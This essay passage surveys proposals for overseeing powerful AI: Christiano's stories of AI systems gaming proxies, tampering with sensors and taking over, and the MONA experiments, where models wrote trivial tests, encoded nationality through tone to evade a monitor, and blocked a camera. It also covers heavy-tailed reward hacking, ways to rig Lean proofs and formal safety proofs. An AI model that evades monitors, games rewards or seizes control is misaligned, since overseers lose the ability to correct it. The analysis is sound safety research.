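A commenter on the 2020 post gave another reason to distrust risk lists. Suppose that every easy design for a fusion reactor could be turned into a bomb, and that 99% of the people able to invent one would realise this and keep quiet, while the other 1% would publish. A system trained only to predict text, given the opening words of an article on building a reactor, would then write the article of someone who had missed the danger, so its section on risks would leave the danger out. This applies less to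 models trained further to give helpful answers, but it is a good reason to ask for the design and the warnings separately.

One commenter suggested that the system should help only when it believes the user understands the consequences. GPT-N would talk with the inventor until it was clear that he understood and approved of his generator's effects on society. The commenter preferred this to an agent that infers the user's values and acts on them, because that agent could get the values slightly wrong, become too confident to accept correction, or manipulate the user. But the conversation would still have to cover bombs, so the system would have to recognise that the inventor would care about them.

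### Adding critics

Using a separate critic, whose only job is to find ways to abuse a design, relies less on the inventor's imagination. It also gives developers something to train on. William_S, a commenter on the 2022 post, asked why anyone would expect an AI to design a working generator if nobody could train it to say whether people would like the results. Kumar answered that developers can reward a design for the power it produces in a test, but have no similar measure of whether people will be happy. William_S then suggested training critics much as Christiano would, by rewarding objections that convince people.

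He did not think this was enough, because such a critic might learn to make every plan sound terrible, and people would then ignore it when it was right. He called the problem hard but potentially tractable.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth answers the hope that an AI can tell people what to look for with the example of a medieval lord at war with someone who has gunpowder. To the lord, the enemy's preparations look like the work of an alchemist or a witch doctor. An AI could warn him that the powder will explode, but he has no reason to think this more likely than any other claim about a strange ritual. To test the warning, he would have to make explosives by following steps he doesn't understand, from an AI that may not be on his side. If a second AI says that the ritual lets the enemy see distant places, hearing the two argue won't tell the lord which one is right.

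The lord can easily keep his men away from the powder, whoever is right. That works for one warning, but not if his advisers warn him about everything in the enemy's camp. The inventor is also much better off than the lord, because he knows what a bomb is and can show the design to physicists before he publishes it.

He would still have to pick the right physicists. Wentworth thinks that people are bad at telling good practitioners from bad ones in fields they know nothing about, and that they forget this. For example, a show-business writer sees that a newspaper article about his industry is nonsense, then turns the page and believes the foreign news. An inventor choosing among critics has the same problem, although he can at least test them on designs with known faults.

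His historical example is leaded gasoline. It made engines run more smoothly, but a laboratory test could not have shown the damage to people's minds, which took decades and a great many cars to appear. The history is worse than he suggests, because in 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton and other specialists warned that lead from exhaust could poison the public. Companies went on selling leaded gasoline, and the people making that choice were not the ones who would suffer for it.

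### Whether this is misuse

Several later commenters on *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* objected to treating it as a story about misaligned AI, because the system did what its user asked and did not try to take over anything. One called it a case of a very dangerous technology becoming available to everyone, which could end the world even if every AI were perfectly obedient. He proposed keeping the weights of powerful models private, limiting what released models can do, and making them resist retraining for dangerous purposes.

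A different commenter had suggested that only the designers use such a system, and that they immediately ask it how to make AI safe. The reply was that restricting access is necessary but not sufficient. A small, well-meaning group could still ask for the generator and forget to ask about misuse, and the group might not know what to ask to check the system's answer about AI safety. Keeping the weights private has the same weakness, since the inventor meant no harm.

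The objection about misuse shows that the inventor should not have chosen alone. If a critic had warned him and he had decided that cheap electricity was worth the risk, he would have been choosing for everyone whom misuse could harm.

### What Drexler's critics would add

In Drexler's open agency, varied critics help select among proposals. Wentworth's inventor had only one planner and his own judgement, so the story as told supports Drexler's arrangement at least as much as it undermines it. Drexler also hopes that language models, combined with well-grounded models of the world, will give people a more complete picture of the threats and options they face, possibly including some they did not think to ask about.

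People would still decide which critics to appoint. The battery factory has one critic for the coating's chemistry and another for the wastewater because somebody thought of both. A company could ask another system to suggest missing critics, and this would probably help a good deal. But if the company's directors could not understand why a suggested critic was needed, they would be in the lord's position.

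Drexler's other safeguard, working in small steps and looking at the results of each, gives little warning here. The prototype works, the first hundred houses have power, and the machine passes every inspection. Releasing the plans is the decisive step, and nobody can undo it. If a company instead built the generators behind a fence and sold only the electricity, its critics would have years to discover the problem while the company could still shut the generators down.

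## Firms and officials who choose by what they can measure: Christiano's stories

A company that isolates its generators can shut them down if its instruments show a problem. Paul Christiano has written two accounts in which people keep the formal right to choose and have plenty of instruments, but gradually stop understanding what the readings mean.

In the first, *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano doubted the usual picture of AI catastrophe, in which a powerful and malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. He described two other ways things could go wrong if people fail to build AI that tries to do what its users intend.

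### Steering by proxies

Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Helping Bob work out whether Alice would bring about the kind of society he wants is much harder, because there is no quick way to tell whether the help was any good. Christiano also contrasted reducing reported crime with preventing crime, and increasing someone's wealth on paper with increasing their real control over resources. Trial and error already works better for the easily measured goal in each pair, and he expected machine learning to widen the difference by letting people try an enormous number of strategies.

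So people will choose by proxies, and the proxies will stop matching what they are meant to measure. Companies will still pursue profit, but the most profitable strategies will eventually be manipulating customers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. When investors try to change the world with their money, their advisers will persuade them that they have succeeded. Police forces will make people feel safe by hiding failures and suppressing complaints. Legislators will pass laws that seem to solve problems, while voters become less able to see what the problems are.

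Christiano thought people would fix such failures for a while by noticing them, improving the proxies and banning the worst abuses. Eventually this work would become too complicated for people to reason through, and they would hand it to systems that also learn by trial and error from something easy to measure. There may never be a moment when most people agree that things have gone wrong. Many would be getting richer, and a country that stopped would fall behind the others.

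### Systems that gain influence by being useful

In his other account, training keeps whatever performs well. If training sometimes produces a system that acts to increase its own influence, that system will also do its assigned work well, because good work brings it more work, money and wider permissions. Developers who select for performance will keep it and copy it.

Christiano did not know how often this would happen. It could be common, because many different goals would lead a system to seek influence. But developers change successful systems a little at a time, so a system might already be doing roughly what they want before it is clever enough to benefit from doing anything else. He thought influence-seeking systems would very plausibly appear by default. He considered it less likely, but possible, that they would appear almost every time even if developers tried hard to prevent it.

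Influence-seeking systems would also be hard to remove. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem nice, seeming nice becomes the best way to get responsibility. Christiano compared attempts to suppress such systems to an immune system, which works only while it can outthink what it is looking for. Once AI is more sophisticated than people, they will need AI to do the suppressing, and training may favour influence-seeking in that AI too. The AI critics in Drexler's model are an immune system of this kind. Yudkowsky's worry about them involves a bargain between two AIs, but Christiano's does not, since the same training pressure could act on the planners and the critics separately.

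Early on, influence-seeking systems would mostly provide useful services. Some would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears, and such small failures might prompt people to act. The danger comes when people depend so much on automation that they could not recover if many systems failed together. A war or a cyberattack might trigger such a widespread failure. It could also happen quietly, for example if generals gave an order one day and the automated army ignored it.

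Some readers have thought these stories gentler than they are. One commenter objected that Christiano's wording makes people forget about robot armies, although any army that mattered by then would be robotic. The commenter quoted a Vox article that described the first scenario as human irrelevance rather than extinction.

### Audits, cameras and watchdogs

Christiano's second account, *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, appeared in 2021 and portrays people as far more competent. "Outer" refers to the objective developers train a system to pursue, which may not match what they want. AI systems design factories, run warehouses, choose investments and help the American military decide which drones to buy. At first, people can follow the reasons for each proposal. Later, they can't say why one robot design is better than another, or judge an argument that depends on the price of electricity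 in six months, so they start judging by results, such as whether investors make money, customers like the products and cities survive in war games.

In Christiano's stories, choosing by what can be measured goes wrong several times. A financial adviser puts a client into a Ponzi scheme, which pays early investors with later investors' money. A factory colludes with its auditors to report sales it never made. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that everything there looks fine. People fix each problem by training advisers with a large penalty for investments that later turn out to be fraudulent, correcting the audited figures, and using satellites to check on the city.

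They then audit the auditors and install so many cameras that nobody could tamper with them all. This works in the sense that reports of trouble stay rare. But AI systems now build most of the sensors, write the regulations on drones and run the complicated bookkeeping that identifies who sent a drone. Because nobody is dying, people know the treaties between countries work, but they could not explain what the treaties do.

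For a time, AI watchdogs can explain why a particular factory should worry people, and people act on what they learn. Later, people can't tell real warnings from false ones, because a watchdog trained to find frightening stories will always find some. An ordinary auditor finds no problem, while a more sceptical one always finds a problem that it can't demonstrate in a way people would understand. Eventually the machines tamper with the sensors, seize the data centres and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene, while every report still looks good.

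People could reject each new proposal, and for much of the story they could have shut everything down. But a country that did this alone would have become militarily irrelevant, and its own AI systems could produce convincing forecasts of that outcome.

### How far this supports the critics of selection

The 2021 story supports the critics on one important point, that people can keep the right to refuse every plan and still lose control. In its world, which is close to the one Drexler recommends, many separate systems propose, criticise, build and inspect, with people nominally in charge. Drexler would have people reject plans that come with poor explanations, but in the story anyone who did so would fall behind rivals who accept such plans. The disagreement is then about competition as well as judgement. Drexler argues that strategic decisions leave time for people, but this does not settle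 it, because a company's directors may have a week to consider a proposal they could not understand in a year.

The stories give much less support to Yudkowsky's argument about the nanosystem, in which the committee's first mistake could be fatal. Christiano's people approve thousands of plans, many of which make their lives better. A committee that examined any one of them might correctly find nothing to reject, because the harm comes from the plans' combined effects. The harm also takes years to develop, so people have many chances to notice and correct errors, and for a long time they succeed. Christiano thinks checking a plan is usually much easier than making one. His stories are consistent with this, though in them even checking eventually becomes too hard.

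The machines in the 2021 story also differ from the ones Yudkowsky fears, because they keep pursuing what their training rewarded, which is making things look good to people. Christiano suspected that some people at MIRI would find this very implausible, since they expect other goals to emerge first. His story makes the technical problem somewhat harder than he expected, society more competent and the outcome worse. He guessed that the move from a slightly strange world to a radically transformed one would take three to 30 years. The story assumes about three, and he thought it would be much less frightening if people had longer.

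### Why the best-scoring plan disappoints

Part of Christiano's mechanism is ordinary statistics. A company that picks the highest-scoring of many plans tends to pick one whose score is too high, even if its scoring is fair on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In one of their examples, a decision maker compares three options that are all worth zero. Her estimates are unbiased, with errors that follow a bell curve and have a standard deviation of one. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so she should expect to be disappointed by that much. With ten options, the figure is 1.54.

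Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, reproduces a short proof that this holds generally. The chosen plan scores at least as high as the plan that is really best, and its true value is no higher. Its error, meaning its score minus its true value, is therefore at least as high as the best plan's error. Which plan is really best doesn't depend on the errors, so the best plan's error averages zero, and the chosen plan's error averages zero or more.

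The effect is weaker if the options really differ. If three options lie one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this from 0.22 after a reader found an error in their simulation. With this spacing, the decision maker still picks the best option 73% of the time.

Suppose the battery company's planners produce 100 plans. Their true values follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and each score is the true value plus an independent error. If the errors also have a standard deviation of 1, the scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4, and the highest score averages about 3.5. Since half the variance in scores comes from real differences, the plan with that score is worth about 1.8 on average. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2, only a fifth of the variance comes from real differences.

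| Number of plans | Standard deviation of errors | Best score | True value of that plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 2 | 5.6 | 1.1 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 2 | 8.6 | 1.7 |

Selection helps in every row, because a plan picked at random would be worth 0 on average. A larger search also finds better plans, though it increases the disappointment. Smith and Winkler recommend treating the scores as noisy and combining them with what people expected beforehand. For example, the directors might compare a plan that scores 3 in a field where errors have a standard deviation of 2 with one that scores 2 where errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. The corrected values are 0.6 and 1.6, so they should choose the second plan, despite its lower score. But to make this correction they need to know how large the errors are, and in Christiano's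 later world they would probably have to ask an AI.

### When a wider search makes things worse

The arithmetic is this reassuring only because it assumes that errors follow a bell curve, which makes very large ones extremely rare. Judging a Ponzi scheme by its accounts produces a very large error, because they look better than any honest fund's while the scheme's true value is close to nothing.

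Suppose an adviser compares funds whose values and errors follow the bell curves above, each with a standard deviation of 1, but each fund has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a fraud whose accounts add 10 points to its score. A list of 100 funds includes a fraud about 10% of the time, and the adviser's pick is worth about 1.6 on average. A list of 1,000 includes one about 63% of the time, and the pick's average value falls to about 1.0. If each fraud also destroys 5 points of value, the average pick from 1,000 funds is worth about −2.2, so the client would do better with a fund chosen at random.

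*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) works out what happens when people choose plans by demanding higher and higher scores on an imperfect measure. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The paper considers errors that are heavy-tailed, as financial returns are, meaning that the chance of an error larger than x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. If the errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the plans that qualify falls back to the average of all plans as the required score rises. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the qualifying plans keeps rising.

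A plan can reach a score of 20 by being very good, by having a very large error, or by some of both. If quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, the most likely combination is about 10 points of each. If the errors are heavy-tailed, an enormous error is much more likely, and the plan behind it is usually ordinary.

Kwa and colleagues focused mainly on how companies train chatbots. Developers often train a model to earn high scores from a second model, which has learned to predict people's ratings, and penalise the first model for moving too far from its original behaviour. If the scoring errors are heavy-tailed, this penalty may not help. The model can raise its average score without limit by behaving as before nearly all the time and occasionally producing an output that mistakenly gets an enormous score.

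They then tested two publicly available scoring models, one small and one medium-sized. The scores looked light-tailed on most tests, which suggests that the errors are too. A computer search for text with extreme scores found only modest ones. These results are encouraging for those models, though the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

Light-tailed errors are not enough if they depend on the quality of the plan. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which a judge scores excellent and terrible plans perfectly but makes large errors about middling ones. Its errors follow a bell curve and average zero at every level of quality. The highest scores still go to middling plans, because large errors produce such scores more often than excellent plans do. Earlier experiments found that training too hard against small scoring models makes results worse, and Kwa and colleagues think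 this kind of dependence is the likely explanation.

Christiano's proxies probably combine both problems. A measure of public safety may be accurate for an ordinary police force but very inaccurate for one that has learned to suppress complaints. A search for the best figures will pick out the second kind of force.

### Approving steps without waiting for results

If judging by results rewards tricks that nobody understands, developers could instead train AI systems on whether each step looks sensible to an overseer beforehand. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *MONA*, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The senior author was Rohin Shah, who had debated dangerous plans with Yudkowsky.

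In ordinary reinforcement learning, training credits an early step with the rewards that arrive later, so a model can learn to take an early step that sets up a later trick. Farquhar and colleagues call this multi-step reward hacking. Under MONA, each step receives only its immediate reward plus an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be, made without seeing what happens next. The model can still learn to pursue long plans, but only as far as the overseer expects each step to help.

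In the first of three experiments comparing the methods, a version of Google's Gemini model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The first stage rewarded tests for being correct but not for being thorough. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivially easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the task. The model trained with MONA earned lower measured scores but did better on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The researchers had prompted the model to start as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve, which makes the setting somewhat artificial.

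In the second, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then used only the rewritten text to accept or reject the applicant. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model never triggered the monitor but still conveyed the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. Under MONA, it did about as well as possible without knowing the nationality.

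The third was a simple grid on which a program earned a point for each box it pushed into a hole. A camera ended the game once it saw a box go in. Programs that planned far enough ahead learned to block the camera with one box and then push in both. The MONA version pushed in one box, as intended. When the researchers made the overseer's estimates less accurate, the MONA version could still do well without cheating if they let it plan a few steps ahead.

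In the loan experiment, the result most relevant to Christiano's stories came when the researchers let a fixed copy of the model finish each application and used the resulting score as the overseer's approval. The tone trick came back, because approval now depended on results. Farquhar and colleagues warn that an overseer could bring it back accidentally by asking a prediction market. Traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, and the overseer would then reward the trick without knowing it existed.

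MONA can keep a program from learning good actions that its overseer doesn't recognize as good. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. One of its moves looked like a blunder to leading players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have marked it down, so a program trained with MONA might never have learned it. Farquhar and colleagues advise against using MONA on current systems, whose mistakes developers can still catch by other means. MONA also can't prevent tricks that take only one step, such as flattering the user or copying the expected answers into the code, and a model can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step. The steps have to be small enough to judge, which might mean very small for a strongly superhuman system.

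Heath (2026), an independent researcher, followed up on the grid experiment in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. In data released with the original paper, ordinary training blocked the camera in 91.5% of games, while MONA with perfect approval never did and played as intended 99.9% of the time. Heath replaced the perfect approval with approval from simple models that had to learn what to approve. In his best run the program never blocked the camera, but it played as intended only 11.9% of the time. He trained for a few thousand steps at most, compared with about a million originally, and mostly ran each version once. He also pointed out that a program that fails at everything has no chance to cheat. The run is therefore little evidence about whether learned approval is safe, though it suggests that good approval is hard to produce.

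How much profit a company would lose by using MONA matters for the 2021 story. If using only understandable plans cost a company 2% of its profits, it might accept the loss, or a regulator might require it to. If it cost half the company's profits, rivals who judge by results would probably win, and people would face the choice that Christiano describes.

### When people can correct course

Institutions do correct bad measures. The American bank Wells Fargo pushed its branch staff to sell each customer more accounts, and staff may have opened as many as 3.5 million that customers had not authorised. Customers could see the strange accounts, journalists reported the pressure on staff, and regulators fined the bank in 2016. This worked because people outside the bank could observe what the sales figures were supposed to represent. But it took years, and the bank changed little in that time.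 If a company replaces its AI planners every six months and takes two years to discover a fault in its measure, four generations of planners will have worked towards the faulty measure.

Even a successful correction has a limited effect on systems that learn from it. The adviser in the 2021 story learns to avoid investments that someone will eventually recognise as fraud, which rules out all fraud only if someone always finds out.

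Competition can also expose errors, since an honest adviser gains customers by showing that a rival's fund is a fraud. This works only if customers can confirm the accusation and the rivals don't all profit from the same mistake. Before the financial crisis of 2008, three large agencies competed to rate American mortgage securities, and all three gave top ratings to many that failed. The sellers paid for the ratings and could switch to a more generous agency. Comparing rivals can't reveal an error they share. If every planner uses the same mistaken forecast of battery prices, their plans may still be ranked correctly, but all will look more profitable than they are. More competitors can also make oversight harder. Christiano, in *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, agreed that people have a better chance of understanding AI systems when there are fewer of them and more human work goes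 into each.

People can also reverse a step while they still have another way of doing the job and nobody powerful would stop them. A company can cancel a contract with an AI supplier if its former staff are still available. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano imagined people losing this option after delegating their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. They would have no other way to get the work done, and the AIs would mostly not want the change undone and could stop anyone who tried.

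A city that lets software run its buses could still employ enough dispatchers to run them by hand, and have them do so one day a month. The city could then switch the software off at any time, but keeping that option would cost money every year. The dispatchers would look like waste in every budget until the city needed them, and a planner told to cut costs would propose dismissing them first.

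## Mathematical proofs that a computer can check

If an AI writes a mathematical proof in a formal language, a small program can check every step. The person who uses the result then does not have to trust the AI or follow its reasoning.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program in which people or AI systems write mathematics as code. Suppose a student wants to prove in Lean that the sum of two even numbers is even. She first defines a number n as even if some whole number k satisfies n = k + k. If her two numbers are k + k and m + m, she has to supply a number whose double is their sum, in this case k + m. Lean then confirms that (k + k) + (m + m) equals (k + m) + (k + m), using rules for rearranging sums that earlier proofs in its library established. A thousand-page proof contains many more steps, but each one still applies a fixed rule to one of a few axioms or to something already proved.

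Most of Lean helps people find and shorten proofs, and a mistake in that part does little harm. Lean passes every finished proof to its kernel, a program of a few thousand lines that checks each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Experts have to get only that small program right, and nobody has to vet the people or machines that write the proofs. In September 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, Anthropic announced that a swarm of its agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, producing about 13 million lines of code. People can know that the final theorem follows from the axioms without reading those lines.

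A dishonest author could still try to cheat in a few ways. Lean lets users fill a gap with the word "sorry" or add an axiom that assumes what they were supposed to prove, but it can also list every assumption behind a theorem, including such gaps. A Lean file can run code on the computer that processes it, so a careful checker isolates that computer and sends only the finished proof to a separate kernel. The kernel might contain a bug that a very capable AI could exploit, but programmers have written several kernels independently, and a false proof would have to get past all of them.

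When a computer checks a false proof, the chance of rejection (t in the nanosystem formula) is close to one. Unlike the committee's chance of rejection, it barely depends on whether a student or a hostile superintelligence wrote the proof.

### What a proof alone could do

Yudkowsky, who doubts that people can check any output strong enough to save the world, was very interested in this case. In their 2021 debate, Ngo asked whether his view ruled out an AI that makes dramatic progress in mathematics without killing everyone. Yudkowsky said it ruled out very little. He thought that if an AI could carry out a pivotal act just by proving theorems, without explaining them to people, this would "immediately trump everything else as the obvious line of research to pursue". He added that he still wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everybody.

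That reservation is about the AI that finds the proof, which could still be dangerous to run even though the kernel makes the proof safe to rely on. The other difficulty is that, outside Yudkowsky's story of the helpful aliens, nobody knows of a theorem whose proof would by itself stop people from building dangerous AI.

Drexler expects proofs to become useful through software. A program is a mathematical object, so a statement such as "no message from outside can make this program reveal the password" can be a theorem. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he predicts that advanced models will increasingly write code together with proofs about it, and remarks that "the proof checks or it doesn't". He also expects AI to produce provably secure software at scale. This would support his hope that people can build strong defences before any hostile AI appears, because even a superhuman attacker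 cannot find a flaw that a correct theorem rules out and would have to look for one the theorem doesn't cover.

### OpenAI's manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 open problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. OpenAI called the system an "internal frontier model", so it was probably not the shallow model specialized in proofs that Yudkowsky had thought might be safe enough to build.

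Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the release within days in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63% of the 372 it published and solutions to special cases of another 27%. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and Quanta Magazine put it at about a third, perhaps because the two counted differently. OpenAI promised to add more formal proofs as it obtained them.

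Readers have to rely on ordinary mathematical review for the rest. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue of part of the release, quotes OpenAI's warning that "some of the unformalized results could have issues". One day after publication, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error broke an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company also revised 14 others. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, told Retraction Watch, a site that tracks withdrawn research, that he expected people to find more errors. Leech and colleagues regard such repairs as normal for research at the frontier.

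Errors can spread because the manuscripts depend on one another. One paper argues that no algorithm can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in fractions. This would settle a famous question, but the argument relies on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed those when Leech and colleagues wrote. If each of the three papers had an independent 10% chance of a fatal mistake, there would be about a 27% chance that the conclusion lacked a valid proof.

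The most striking formalised result is about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly prime numbers are spaced. The Riemann hypothesis places all the important zeros on the line where the real part is 1/2. OpenAI's model wrote a 199-page proof that none has a real part above 7/8. Mathematicians had previously excluded zeros from only a narrow sliver of that region. The Lean version of the statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the zeta function from Mathlib, Lean's public library. Leech and colleagues concluded that this leaves little room for rigging, and they pointed to separate files in which someone outside the company had repeated the check. A mathematician who only wants to know whether the theorem is true can therefore read the nine-line statement instead of the 199-page proof.

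OpenAI announced three more results on 26 October. One contradicts the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about the minimum time any program needs to solve certain problems. OpenAI released a Lean proof, but according to Inc. Russia, three specialists still agreed to lead an examination of the result, including two who had helped to formulate the hypothesis in 1999. Another result concerns whether Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, rests on firm foundations. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept that 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders have to trust OpenAI and the committee it chose.

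Formal checking was meanwhile getting faster. By November, Anthropic's researchers could do in 30 hours what had taken 11 days in September. Axiom Math, a start-up, formalised the classification of finite simple groups, an argument spread over tens of thousands of pages that no person had fully understood. The company said it found 96 errors in 47 published papers along the way, all minor and correctable. Independent experts told Quanta Magazine they were satisfied with Axiom's work. Faster formalisation can thus help check mathematics where human review has been weak for decades. But the quality of formalisations has varied. In May, Meta had claimed to formalise 26 mathematics textbooks, but the results were full of errors.

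### What the kernel does not check

When a theorem has both an English proof and a Lean proof, the kernel checks only the Lean one. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading public model, to translate into Lean an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof wrongly factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the model returned a valid Lean proof using the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation might conclude that the original argument was sound.

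Bastounis and colleagues then looked at OpenAI's most famous result, a proof from September 2026 that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. One lemma in the English paper bounds a quantity using four more derivatives of a function than the quantity itself involves. The closest Lean theorem uses five more, so it is weaker, and its proof uses a somewhat different method. Elsewhere, both the bound and the argument for it differ. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the English proof is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code proves the theorem. OpenAI replied that its model may have come up with two separate proofs.

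This matters little to someone who just wants to use the theorem, but it matters more to anyone who hopes to learn from the explanation, which may contain errors that the kernel did not check. Drexler would have people reject plans with poor explanations, but a good explanation attached to a valid proof could still describe a different argument.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that faithfully translating arbitrary mathematical text is harder than Wentworth's example of telling whether an arbitrary program will stop. That rules out an automatic translator that works perfectly on every text, but a mathematician can still compare one short statement with its formal version, which is usually the comparison that matters for trusting a theorem.

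Even a short formal statement can misstate the problem it is meant to express. In Lean's natural numbers, 3 − 5 equals 0, because there are no negative numbers. A conjecture that some difference is never negative would therefore be trivially true if someone stated it with natural numbers. Google DeepMind runs *Formal Conjectures*, a public collection of open problems written in Lean, and asks volunteers to report and fix statements that do not match the original problem. Four days after OpenAI's release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that its formal statements matched the problems OpenAI claimed to have solved.

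The same gap appears in software. Suppose a hospital wants a program that lists waiting patients with the most urgent first. Its programmers specify that no patient may appear below someone less urgent, and an AI supplies a program with a proof that it always obeys this rule. The proof is valid, but the program returns an empty list every time, so no patient gets seen.

The programmers would spot this at once and add a requirement that every waiting patient appear exactly once. They would find it harder to notice that "urgent" means whatever number a tired nurse typed in at the front desk. A proof can't supply a requirement that people forgot, just as a working fusion generator wouldn't prompt its inventor to ask about bombs.

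### Proving that a plan is safe

An engineer can prove theorems about a description of a river but not about the river itself. People therefore need a description good enough to rely on before they can use proofs for plans that act on the world. In *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* (2022), Dalrymple (davidad) set out how his own open agency would do this. It would separate learning about the world from planning, and planning from acting.

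First, AI systems write a formal model of the relevant part of the world, from the chemistry of the waste to the fish downstream. Scientists review it much as programmers review code, and they have to understand it as well as they understand existing science. Some of the AI systems search for events the model allows but that would astonish a scientist, because such events are likely to result from mistakes in the model.

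Other systems help people write down what they want in the model's terms. Some of these look for outcomes that satisfy the written requirements but that people would hate. Such a system would find the hospital's empty list before anybody installed the program.

An AI then searches for a policy, a rule for what to do in each situation. A separate program proves limits on how likely the policy is to break the requirements. AI systems can suggest shortcuts that make this checking faster, but they cannot change its result, so nobody needs to trust them. When asked what would happen if the AI that finds the policy had bad motives, davidad answered that the checking covers misbehaviour from any cause, as long as the requirements forbid it.

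People in the affected groups still decide whether to use a policy, perhaps by a weighted vote. Another program first looks for a compromise among the groups, and they receive a report comparing the policy with leaving things as they are. An approved policy runs for a fixed period, which could be decades for the most ambitious uses, and assigns short, limited jobs to other systems.

The model can't include everything. A board game can be modeled perfectly because its rules define it completely, but no one has a complete set of rules for how a river behaves. Davidad requires only that the model cover enough of what matters. He would interpret it conservatively, as a set of models that probably contains something close to reality. A plan passes only if it meets the requirements under every model in the set.

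Suppose the company must keep cobalt in the river below a legal limit for 20 years. Its scientists have three models that differ in how low the water gets in dry summers, and the chance of breaking the limit is 0.2%, 0.5% or 0.9%, depending on the model. The company can then prove that the chance is below 1% without deciding how likely each model is, because any weighted average of the three figures is at most 0.9%.

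Now suppose someone points out that cobalt settles in the mud and that a flood could stir it up. With a fourth model that includes this, the chance is 30%, and the proof fails until the company installs better filters. If nobody thinks of the mud, the proof succeeds and is logically correct, but the models it relies on don't match the real river. The AI systems that look for surprising events would not necessarily help, because they find things the model wrongly allows, not things it wrongly leaves out.

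Something similar has already happened in computer security. In 2018 researchers showed that most modern processors can leak secrets through tiny differences in timing. Proofs about software had generally assumed a simpler machine without such leaks, so the proofs were still valid even though attackers could get the secrets.

Scientists could add models with room for unknown processes, but if those models allow almost anything, no plan will pass. A commenter who tried to restate the proposal thought its success depended on a balance. The set of models must be wide enough that, for any trick a hostile AI attempts, at least one model exposes it, but narrow enough that reasonable plans still pass. The commenter didn't defend the idea, and noted that the search for a passing plan would itself tend to find plans that exploit any weakness in the theorem. He thought that if the balance is possible,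 a tiny example ought to demonstrate it, and reported that davidad agreed and had such a demonstration on his list.

Davidad thought that if one of his assumptions proved false, people would find out before acting on a plan, so the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". That seems right if the search finds no plan that passes. It is more doubtful if the model omits a danger nobody knows about, as in the river example, because the omission makes it easier to prove a plan safe.

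Another objection is that people are bad at judging formal requirements even a few hundred lines long, so it might be better to ask them directly whether they like a plan. Davidad replied that people's informal judgement is inconsistent and full of mistakes, especially about plans. He wanted to specify a cautious property, not everything people value. It would limit some of the worst outcomes and guarantee a minimum, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living. He compared this to law, which has reduced harm by defining more and more precisely what counts as definitely bad.

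He also pointed out that Google's several billion lines of code work reliably, and that at least three people have reviewed each line. This is encouraging for long formal texts, but Google finds and repairs many of its mistakes after release, and a requirement that governs an irreversible plan has to be right beforehand. Davidad would let AI assistants help people read the formal text, but warned that the assistants' summaries could be untruthful and couldn't replace understanding the text itself.

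When someone called the whole plan far too ambitious and suggested starting with simple artificial worlds, davidad agreed with that starting point. In March 2024 he marked the 2022 proposal as largely out of date and referred readers to his thesis for Safeguarded AI, a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. He still considered the programme an open agency architecture. It also combines a world model, a specification and a proof, and ARIA planned to try it out in limited settings such as energy networks.

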